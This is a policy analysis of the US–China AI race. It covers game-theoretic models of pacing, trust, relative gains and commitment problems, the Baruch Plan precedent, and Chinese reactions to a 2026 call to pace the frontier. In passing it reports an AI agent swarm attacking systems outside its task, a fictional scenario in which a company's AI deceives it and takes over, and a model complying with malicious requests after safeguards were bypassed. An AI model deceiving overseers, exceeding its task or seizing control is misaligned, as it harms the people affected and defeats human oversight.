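In the models so far, each player makes a single decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each sees what the other does. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold.

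Above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard grows, or at least does not fall, with distance above the threshold. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up with them.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Three regions follow, depending on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold onward as harmful as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

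| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

If both firms race instead of advancing with the threshold, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g* and their profits by (1 − *g*)(α − β). This difference in profit growth is the lower limit on the hazard. Below it, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have nothing to gain from a slowdown.

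In the middle region, both countries would prefer to slow down together, but each does best by racing if it expects the other to race regardless. The region's upper limit reflects the growth a leader gives up by slowing alone, (1 − *g*)α. Above that limit, a leader at the threshold gains from slowing for a while even if the laggard never slows, so a race at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

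None of these regions is a prisoner's dilemma. If a firm speeds up while its rival holds back, the rival sees this and responds at once, so the firm cannot profit for long from the rival's restraint.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limits from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then brings little extra growth. A higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing. But if safety research starts far behind, the leader keeps racing even in a pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up growth for a long time while the danger continued.

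### What pacing does to the leader's advantage

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the laggard keeps racing, so the gap between them closes. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the maximum speed is 0.5 for safety research and 1 for capability, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the laggard starts with 0.10. The leader advances only as fast as safety research, which is half the laggard's speed, so the laggard catches up in 0.2 units of time.

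The leader gains from giving up its advantage if this brings lasting safety, but loses if the laggard does not reciprocate. For each unit of its current profit rate, the leader gets a long-run value of 0.345 by racing from the start. If it slows down and both firms race again once they are level, it gets 0.340. By the same formulas, it gets 0.370 if the laggard joins it in pacing.

Whether the leader gains from slowing down also depends on the size of its lead. If it were 0.30 ahead instead of 0.10, slowing at once would be worth 0.344 even with a cooperative laggard, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing. The leader would have to hold back three times as long before the laggard caught up and both could advance together.

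Roussel and colleagues' model has the opposite pattern, in which a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause. In that model, a joint pause doesn't change the leader's chance of winning. A leader that is further ahead may therefore be more willing to freeze the gap but less willing to let it close.

The players in this model are firms, and states differ from firms in ways that could make pacing easier or harder. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted the losses to society, as a government might.

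Governments may also care more about relative power, which would bring β closer to α. In this model, that makes an agreement more valuable but no easier to trust. With β at 1.8 instead of 1, the lower limit in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the upper limit stays at 1. Mutual racing then brings so little benefit that even a small hazard makes a joint slowdown worthwhile, so there is a much wider range in which both countries would gain from slowing down but racing remains an equilibrium.

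### Hidden progress and distrust

Because companies may keep new models to themselves for a time, Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm can then promise to pace but race in secret for the length of the lag. Its rival responds by racing too, but too late to erase the lead.

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag stays below a maximum. The following figures assume a constant hazard, the same growth rates and speed of safety research as before, and a discount rate of 3, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example. The longest tolerable lag is zero at a hazard of 0.5, about 0.2 units of time at 0.7, and about 0.6 at 0.9. Once the hazard reaches 1, firms can sustain pacing with any lag. The less dangerous both sides believe the technology to be, the more they need to see of each other's unreleased models. Published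 comparisons of Chinese and American systems would not reveal secret acceleration in time.

Distrust can prevent restraint even when everyone would benefit from it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. In one case they examine, every firm would like to stop if its rival did. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

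Better monitoring does not always help. When firms can quickly tell whether a rival has stopped, they lose less by waiting for proof before stopping themselves. At intermediate levels of trust, the temptation to wait can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster detection restores it, because a firm that stops first can then expect its rival to follow almost at once.

### Why the models disagree

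Much of the disagreement about the effect of information comes from differences in what the models let players do with it. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot respond if those rivals change their behaviour, so they learn only whether the race is close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that can observe a rival's conduct can reward restraint and respond to a breakout. Publishing estimates of the gap and allowing inspectors to check for secret training could therefore have opposite effects on the danger.

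Cheating is also worth less the sooner it is detected. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares staying in an agreement, worth 1, with leaving it to try to win a race. Suppose winning is worth 2, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If the other side notices immediately, the defector has about an even chance of winning, so any risk of catastrophe makes leaving worse than staying. If the defector can build a large lead before the other side notices, and so has a 90 per cent chance of winning, staying is better only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 44 per cent.

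Repeated choice can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where cooperation lasts, because today's cheating brings tomorrow's punishment. The arrival of AGI would limit this effect by ending the game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start with a single choice between normal and accelerated development. Let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first and *B* the value of coming second, and let *x* be the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival increases a country's expected reward by

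(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If this gain is greater than *c*, the expected shared cost of accelerated development, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual caution is an equilibrium. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 16, so a shared cost of 10 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each stays cautious until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If caution and haste are equally beneficial in the meantime, the defector gets its gain of 16 only if AGI arrives before the other country responds. Cooperation then lasts as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 10/16, or about 63 per cent. A round represents the time a country needs to notice that the other has accelerated and respond. The threat of retaliation weakens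 if AGI seems closer or detection is slower.

Winner-take-all stakes, the usual argument for racing, do not settle whether a country should race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that slows down alone loses however great the danger, and the paper concludes that competing states end up with less safety than would be best for all. That conclusion follows because the measure has no term for catastrophe.

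Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that a race would increase the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They therefore argue that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A decisive advantage makes winning the race more valuable, but it also gives a state more reason to fight if it is about to lose.

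### Which beliefs lead to which game

The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces much of this to one threshold. Give a joint pause the value 0, winning the value *W* and a catastrophe the value −*D*, and let *q* be the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. A country that builds alone is then certain to finish first and expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. It does better to join a pause when

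*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and if the two are equal, it is 50 per cent. Above the threshold, the countries are in an assurance game. Each still races if it expects the other to, because a country that holds back faces the same risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning. Tan's result depends on this comparison.

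Below the threshold, the game may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives two payoff conditions for this kind of trap. Each country must do better by racing whatever the other does, and both must prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The first condition fails if a country thinks the risk is high, and the second can fail if it thinks the risk is very low, particularly if it expects to win.

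Suppose that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that losing is half as bad as winning is good, and that the leader has a 75 per cent chance of winning a mutual race. The two countries then see different games at the same level of risk:

| Believed chance of catastrophe | Leader's position | Laggard's position |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.5% | Prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause | Prisoner's dilemma |
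| 6.5% to 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 10% | Assurance game | Assurance game |

According to the blog post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, which is at or above the threshold in this example, and Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI. These statements don't show what odds the two governments would use, or how they would weigh a catastrophe against victory.

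Their behaviour does not reveal it either. A government may race because it would exploit its rival's restraint, does not trust its rival to hold back, or prefers the race to any pause. Inspections could help with the first two problems but not the third. If Washington put the risk at 5 per cent in the example above, it would value a mutual race at about 0.14 and a mutual pause at 0, so it would refuse the pause even if it were certain that China would comply.

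## Why the leading country refuses to fix or give up its lead

American officials who reject a slowdown talk about the country's lead and rarely put a number on the chance of catastrophe. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". Trump also suggested that winning would help with the technology's risks.

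### What American officials have said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a similar case in June, in a speech to the Economic Club of New York (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). According to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a hostile account from a Chinese news site, Bessent ranked the risk of China getting ahead above safety and unemployment. He also said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. By September he was using stronger language, saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

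In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejects both a moratorium and a transnational regulator. He says a moratorium would make the US "lose our edge to China". But he also says AI companies should slow down if they want to. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, likewise told the heads of the AI companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

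These positions are hard to reconcile, because if slowing down gives China the edge, it does so whether Congress orders the slowdown or the companies choose it. Johnson and Sacks may object to government compulsion more than to the slowdown itself. The question to Trump was about American industry, and Johnson did not say whether the moratorium would bind China too, so their remarks are better evidence that Washington would refuse to slow down alone than that it would refuse a verified pause by both countries.

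At the September summit Trump agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails, again because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but neither the channel nor the exchange affects the gap. Not all American politicians share the administration's view. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called in September for action to slow AI development.

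The case for refusing a deal rests on four premises: a lead makes the United States safer, the lead will last or grow without a deal, a pause would erode it, and the United States could not regain a lost lead.

### What the lead is worth

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for the first premise with an example from the company's own products. In April, Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects armed forces to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. It expects AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology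 and materials, so a lead in models would produce a lead in other technologies.

The paper also gives a safety reason for wanting the United States in front. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. As in Tan's model, a government that believes its rival is careless has an extra reason to finish first.

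Still, a lead of several months in software is far from enough to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed state. Anthropic itself accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely in its economy and security services. An American official might answer that nobody knows in advance which months will matter. If a new model exposes flaws that take half a year to repair, a six-month lead is enough to do serious damage or to prevent it.

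That is a good reason to want to be first to each new capability, but a weaker reason to refuse a frozen gap, because under a freeze neither country would build the next such model. If a decisive lead is possible, trying to gain one would itself be dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

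### Whether the lead would last without a deal

Anthropic's forecast that the lead can grow depends on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimates that, with tighter American restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their better models help to build the next ones. Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

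This forecast holds only if Washington stops chip smuggling, restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and prevents distillation. In Anthropic's other scenario, where it does not, Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. The administration has moved partly in the opposite direction by exempting Nvidia's H200 from its export controls.

The American lead has survived all these loopholes so far, but most recent estimates of the lag are no larger than the average since 2023. Anthropic's forecast would justify refusing a frozen gap only if the lead grew, so the government would also have to adopt the policies on which the forecast depends.

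### What a pause would cost

Johnson is right about a pause by the United States alone. In Gan's scenario, it would let China catch up in a year. A mutual freeze avoids this, but if both countries keep adding chips, the freeze still shortens the American response window, which is the time the United States has to detect and respond to a breakout before it loses its position.

American officials also have reason to doubt that China would stop. Anthropic describes Chinese companies using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the output of American models. It also mentions federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. A government that sees evasion on this scale will discount a promise from Beijing. However, the Chinese companies were evading restrictions that Washington had imposed on them, so their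 conduct is only indirect evidence of how Beijing would treat an agreement it had signed and benefited from.

### Whether the United States could recover a lost lead

Bessent's remark that there is no day after tomorrow implies that losing the lead would be permanent. Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows why permanence matters. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation cannot deter either of them, because the victim would be dead. If slightly more advanced AI systems can improve themselves faster than any rival can follow, a country that lets itself fall behind might be in the victim's position.

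Anthropic wants a large American lead, but it warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Similarly, in Gan's simulation of a long pause, a leader with far more compute falls behind for a while and then wins.

A large advantage in compute is the main reason to expect the American lead to grow, but it is also the main reason to think that the United States could recover from losing it. The American case is therefore consistent only if China could do something irreversible during a brief lead. Officials who rely on that possibility should say what China could do, because a deal could then restrict that capability without stopping everything else.

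### When a state should care about the gap

A common ceiling could leave the United States better off than racing and still help China more. International relations theorists have long disputed whether that is a reason to refuse. A state that cares about absolute gains considers only how much it gets from a deal, while one that cares about relative gains also considers how much its partner gets.

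Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, expressed the second attitude in a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how strongly the state minds a gap between them. Suppose that a common ceiling and a frozen gap would each give both countries 10 points by making a catastrophe less likely, and that the ceiling would give China another 10 by letting it catch up. The United States then values the ceiling at 10 − 10*k*, so it accepts if *k* is below 1 and refuses if *k* is above 1. Under a frozen gap, both countries gain 10, so the last term is zero and the United States accepts however large *k* is.

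Grieco's formula does not explain where *k* comes from. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) offers an explanation in which states care only about their own welfare, but still worry about a partner's larger gain if the partner could use it to attack them. A deal with unequal gains can collapse if the stronger state would gain more from fighting than it would lose. Otherwise, the gap is harmless and the deal can survive.

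By this test, American concern should depend on how the technology is used. Nuclear weapons would make an open war between the two countries extremely destructive, so a Chinese advantage in industrial or medical AI should not be very threatening. Cyberattacks are much less risky for the attacker, and a state can sometimes carry them out without admitting it, so a gap in cyber capabilities is more dangerous. The same general-purpose model may be good at both medicine and hacking, which makes it harder to negotiate over these uses separately.

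Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that concern over relative gains impedes cooperation most when only two states matter, and less as their number grows. When there are many states, one that turns down a useful deal to hold back a single partner falls behind all the others. Frontier AI is close to the two-country case, so this finding offers Washington little reassurance.

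### Why promises do not reassure a declining power

Even a leader that cares only about its own payoff may refuse to let its rival catch up, because the rival could later use its new strength to demand different terms. A simplified version of the models by Fearon and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows when this fear is justified.

Suppose a leader and a laggard have 100 points to divide, with 10 available in a first period, such as the next year, and 90 in a second period that covers everything afterwards. Instead of making a deal, the leader can race now for the whole stake, with a 75 per cent chance of winning. A race destroys 20 per cent of the stake on average, which represents the risk of an AI catastrophe that ruins both countries.

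Racing now is worth 0.75 × 80 = 60 to the leader and 0.25 × 80 = 20 to the laggard. An agreement would save the 20 points that racing would lose. If the balance of power never changed, both countries would accept any division that gave the leader between 60 and 80.

Now suppose the deal lets the laggard overtake the leader, so that the laggard's chance of winning a later race rises to 60 per cent. No court can hold the laggard to the original bargain, so in the second period it can threaten to race for the remaining 90 points. Racing would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 90 = 43.2 points to the laggard, and it will accept nothing less. This leaves the leader at most 46.8. Even if the leader also took all 10 points in the first period, it would end with 56.8, less than the 60 it gets from racing at once.

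The leader therefore refuses, although both countries would prefer a lasting 70–30 split to a race. If the laggard's chance of winning rose only to 50 per cent, it could demand 36 points in the second period. The leader could then get up to 64 points from the deal and would accept.

The two cases differ in how the shift in power compares with what the agreement saves. The amount that the laggard can secure by racing rises by 23.2 points in the first case and by 16 in the second, while the agreement saves 20 in both. Bargaining breaks down when

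(what the laggard can secure later) − (what it can secure now) > (what agreement saves)

Powell derives that, when bargaining continues indefinitely and both states are patient, a rise of Δ in the laggard's chance of winning prevents agreement if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the benefits that a conflict destroys. With *d* at 20 per cent, the limit is a rise of 25 percentage points. The leader in the two-period example can tolerate a rise of about 31 points, because it can take the whole first-period stake as compensation.

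This result can occur even when neither side is greedy or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had become stronger, and not necessarily a future attack. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but nobody could have made it keep that promise after it had grown stronger.

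### How much catching up a leader can tolerate

The more destructive a race is, the more an agreement saves and the larger the shift in power that a leader can accept. If the leader starts with a 75 per cent chance of winning, as before, the two-period example gives these limits:

| Share of the stake that a race destroys | Highest later chance of winning that the leader will allow the laggard |
|---|---|
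| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 75% |

If a common ceiling gave the two countries even odds in any later race, the leader would accept it only if a race destroyed at least a sixth (about 17 per cent) of the stake. At the 10 per cent risk of catastrophe that some company heads have mentioned, the leader would refuse. These figures are the most favourable to a deal, because they assume that the laggard gives up everything in the first period.

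A frozen gap causes a smaller shift in power, since the laggard gains only from the growth of its chip supply. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit the sources of its new strength, because this makes its rival less likely to attack. Beijing could similarly accept a cap on data centres. The leader could also try to protect itself by threatening to resume the race if the laggard demanded better terms. But the threat becomes less credible as the laggard catches up, because the race is then worth less to the leader.

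A common ceiling on AI would itself cause much of the shift in power, whereas Russia was growing stronger whatever it and Germany agreed. Powell discusses Fearon's model of this kind of bargain, in which each concession weakens the state that makes it. Surprisingly, the states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. The conceding state weakens gradually, and it would not gain by fighting at any step.

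Bargaining can fail if one concession causes a sudden jump in power. In Powell's version, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is again 25 percentage points if conflict destroys 20 per cent of the benefits. Permission to build AI that can automate AI research might be a concession of this size. An American government could therefore have good reason to refuse that concession while accepting a series of smaller ones.

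If the American lead would grow without a deal, however, China would be the declining power and would have a reason to act before the gap became too wide.

### Spending the lead on safety

The leader can also use its lead as time to make its systems safer before the laggard catches up. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that is further ahead takes more precautions for this reason. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings that depend on this choice. The leading American company finds signs that its AI is deceiving it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the company presses on to protect its lead, and the AI eventually takes over. In the other, it slows down and rebuilds the system in a form that people can monitor. The scenario is fiction, but it shows why a lead may do nothing to prevent a loss of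 control if the leader is never willing to use it to slow down.

Anthropic agrees that a lead can help with safety. It argues that in a close race, companies release models sooner and with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also claims that safety talks with China are most promising when the American lead is large. The formal models support the first claim better than the second. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard becomes harder to persuade as the lead grows. A large lead may still get China to negotiate, as Bessent says, without making it more likely to agree to a pause.

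Some safety measures cost so little that they barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from 2025, estimates how much recent American bills would add to the cost of a frontier model. These bills mainly require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. The tests might cost $25 million for a model that costs $25 billion or more to train. People at AI companies suggested that the total would be closer to 1 per cent of training costs, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. Independent audits and checks on where chips are located might add another 1 per cent.

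By this estimate, a tenfold American advantage in compute would fall to about 9.8-fold. The post equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, a 2 per cent increase in costs would shorten it by three to six days, and doubling the cost of training would shorten it by roughly four to seven months.

The post compares this with the effect of chip exports, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, and 10 times as much if it continued. If Washington also allowed large sales of advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about two. A government that rejected safety tests to protect its lead and then approved such sales would have its priorities backwards. The post adds that safety rules might even help the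 United States stay ahead, because they require companies to protect their models from theft and could make smuggled chips easier to trace.

These figures contradict the claim that any guardrail would make the leading country lose the race. They do not justify a pause, which would use up months of the lead rather than days. Slower development falls between a guardrail and a pause, and in Gan's model it can shrink the lead without losing it. How much of the lead to use depends on whether the extra time would make systems safer, and neither Anthropic's paper nor the officials' remarks include an estimate of that.

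### The Baruch Plan

The United States has offered to give up a lead in a dangerous technology once before. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mining, and inspect all others. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

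Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls. Moscow also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

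Either order of steps would have left one country exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons. If the United States had then changed its mind, it would still have had its monopoly and would have known much more about Soviet industry. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

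Neither government could credibly promise to complete the exchange after receiving its half, which is the commitment problem from the two-period example. But even full compliance would not have made them equal, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. An AI leader that agreed to a common ceiling would keep a similar advantage in expertise.

The case also bears on the premises behind today's American refusal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build its own weapon. It tested one in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. Washington had therefore been protecting a monopoly that was about to end. Its stockpile grew from about nine bombs to about 170 during those years, so it kept a large numerical lead after losing the monopoly, which was the more important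 advantage. The monopoly also gave Washington less control over its rival than one might expect, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when it had no bomb.

The United States permanently lost its nuclear monopoly, as pessimists had feared, but the loss did not lead to its defeat. This counts against the idea that losing a lead must be fatal, though a country with self-improving AI might gain more from being ahead than a country with a few dozen nuclear bombs.

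The order of steps was not the only reason the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin had already made the bomb a priority and might have rejected any plan that stopped the Soviet programme. Disputes over the veto and inspections were also serious obstacles. In 1946 the main danger came from deliberate use of the weapons, whereas building advanced AI may itself be dangerous. If it is, an agreement to stop would benefit both countries more than the Baruch Plan could have, and each would have more reason to tolerate a period of exposure.

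Keeping a lead was also expensive. In 1953, as the Soviet Union built up its arsenal, President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles about the burden of staying far enough ahead to deter an attack. In the letter, which Powell quotes, Eisenhower feared that if this burden continued indefinitely, it would drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

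## Why the trailing country refuses a permanent gap

Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a deal that would freeze the gap, so the Chinese government has not had to accept or refuse one. The best evidence of how it might respond is the Chinese reaction to an American executive's call for a slowdown in September 2026, which ministries, state newspapers and academics answered within days.

### Amodei's essay and Beijing's replies

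Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. It gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since about that summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

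The essay sets out three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that the United States would not lose its lead by pacing AI development, and he also proposed ways to widen that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". His essay also called for action against chip smuggling and against remote access to data centres outside China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's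 Daily Online, 2026) quotes his forecast that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", when AI would matter most geopolitically. China would therefore fall further behind during those years, rather than stay at a frozen gap or share a common ceiling with the United States.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that he warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI and called for open and inclusive development. In the reported remarks, Guo did not address Amodei's safety argument or say on what terms China might slow down.

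The Commerce Ministry's position is harder to establish. According to Stan, it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) connects the ministry's remarks to American allegations that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale. The ministry may therefore have been responding to those allegations rather than to the essay.

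Commentators in the state media engaged more closely with the proposal. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory to admit that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains status and a higher valuation when people see its product as decisive for national security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, objected on principle that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages.

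Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, collected blunter views for the same newspaper. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader struggling to keep its advantage wants all its rivals to slow down, but predicted that no company would do so. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

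State newspapers choose whom they quote, and these people do not speak for the government, but their comments contain most of a serious argument against freezing the gap. If the United States keeps better AI permanently, its economy and armed forces may move further ahead of China's. Beijing could not enforce an American promise not to use that advantage. China might have caught up if it had not slowed down. People who call for a slowdown while trying to cut off China's supply of chips may also care more about keeping the lead than about safety.

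### Whether a fixed gap in AI becomes a growing gap in power

Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives a simple example of how a difference in growth could become dangerous. In it, AI systems as able as the best human minds do most white-collar work, and economies more than double every year. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would be about nine times bigger after ten years and "could easily crush its rival".

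If the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American economy becomes 2.5 times as large each year while China's doubles. The ratio of American to Chinese output therefore rises by a factor of 2.5/2 = 1.25 each year, and by 1.25<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.3, over ten years. If the two economies began at the same size, the American economy would end about nine times as large as China's. If it began one and a half times as large, it would end about 14 times as large.

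In general, if the leader grows at rate *g*<sub>L</sub> and the laggard at rate *g*<sub>F</sub>, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the initial ratio between their economies, the ratio after *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> [(1 + *g*<sub>L</sub>)/(1 + *g*<sub>F</sub>)]<sup>*t*</sup>

The outcome depends heavily on how fast both economies grow. In every row below, the leader grows one and a half times as fast as the trailing country.

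| Annual growth of leader and laggard | Increase in the leader's relative size after ten years |
|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | 1.1 times |
| 15% and 10% | 1.6 times |
| 30% and 20% | 2.2 times |
| 150% and 100% | 9.3 times |

At growth rates like those of rich countries today, the balance would shift by about a tenth in ten years. Beijing's fear that the US lead will compound is therefore strongest if it expects AI to transform the economy completely.

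A gap in AI does not have to produce a difference in growth rates. If both economies followed the same path, growing by 150 per cent a year with China eight months behind, the American economy would always be about 1.8 times as large as China's. If the gap in capability were frozen instead, China's systems would never reach the level of the American ones. The American economy would then move ahead once and the ratio would settle if better AI gave a one-off increase in productivity. The ratio would keep rising only if better AI made the economy grow faster year after year, for instance by speeding up research in other fields.

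In Alexander's example, Plan A gives both countries the same ceiling on AI capability, but one economy might still outgrow the other. Compute could make the difference, because a country with more chips can run more copies of an AI system. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the research group Forethought estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which it argues allows more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. Beijing therefore has at least as much reason to worry about chips as about benchmark scores. A freeze on capability combined with a ban on chip sales would be much worse for China than a freeze alone.

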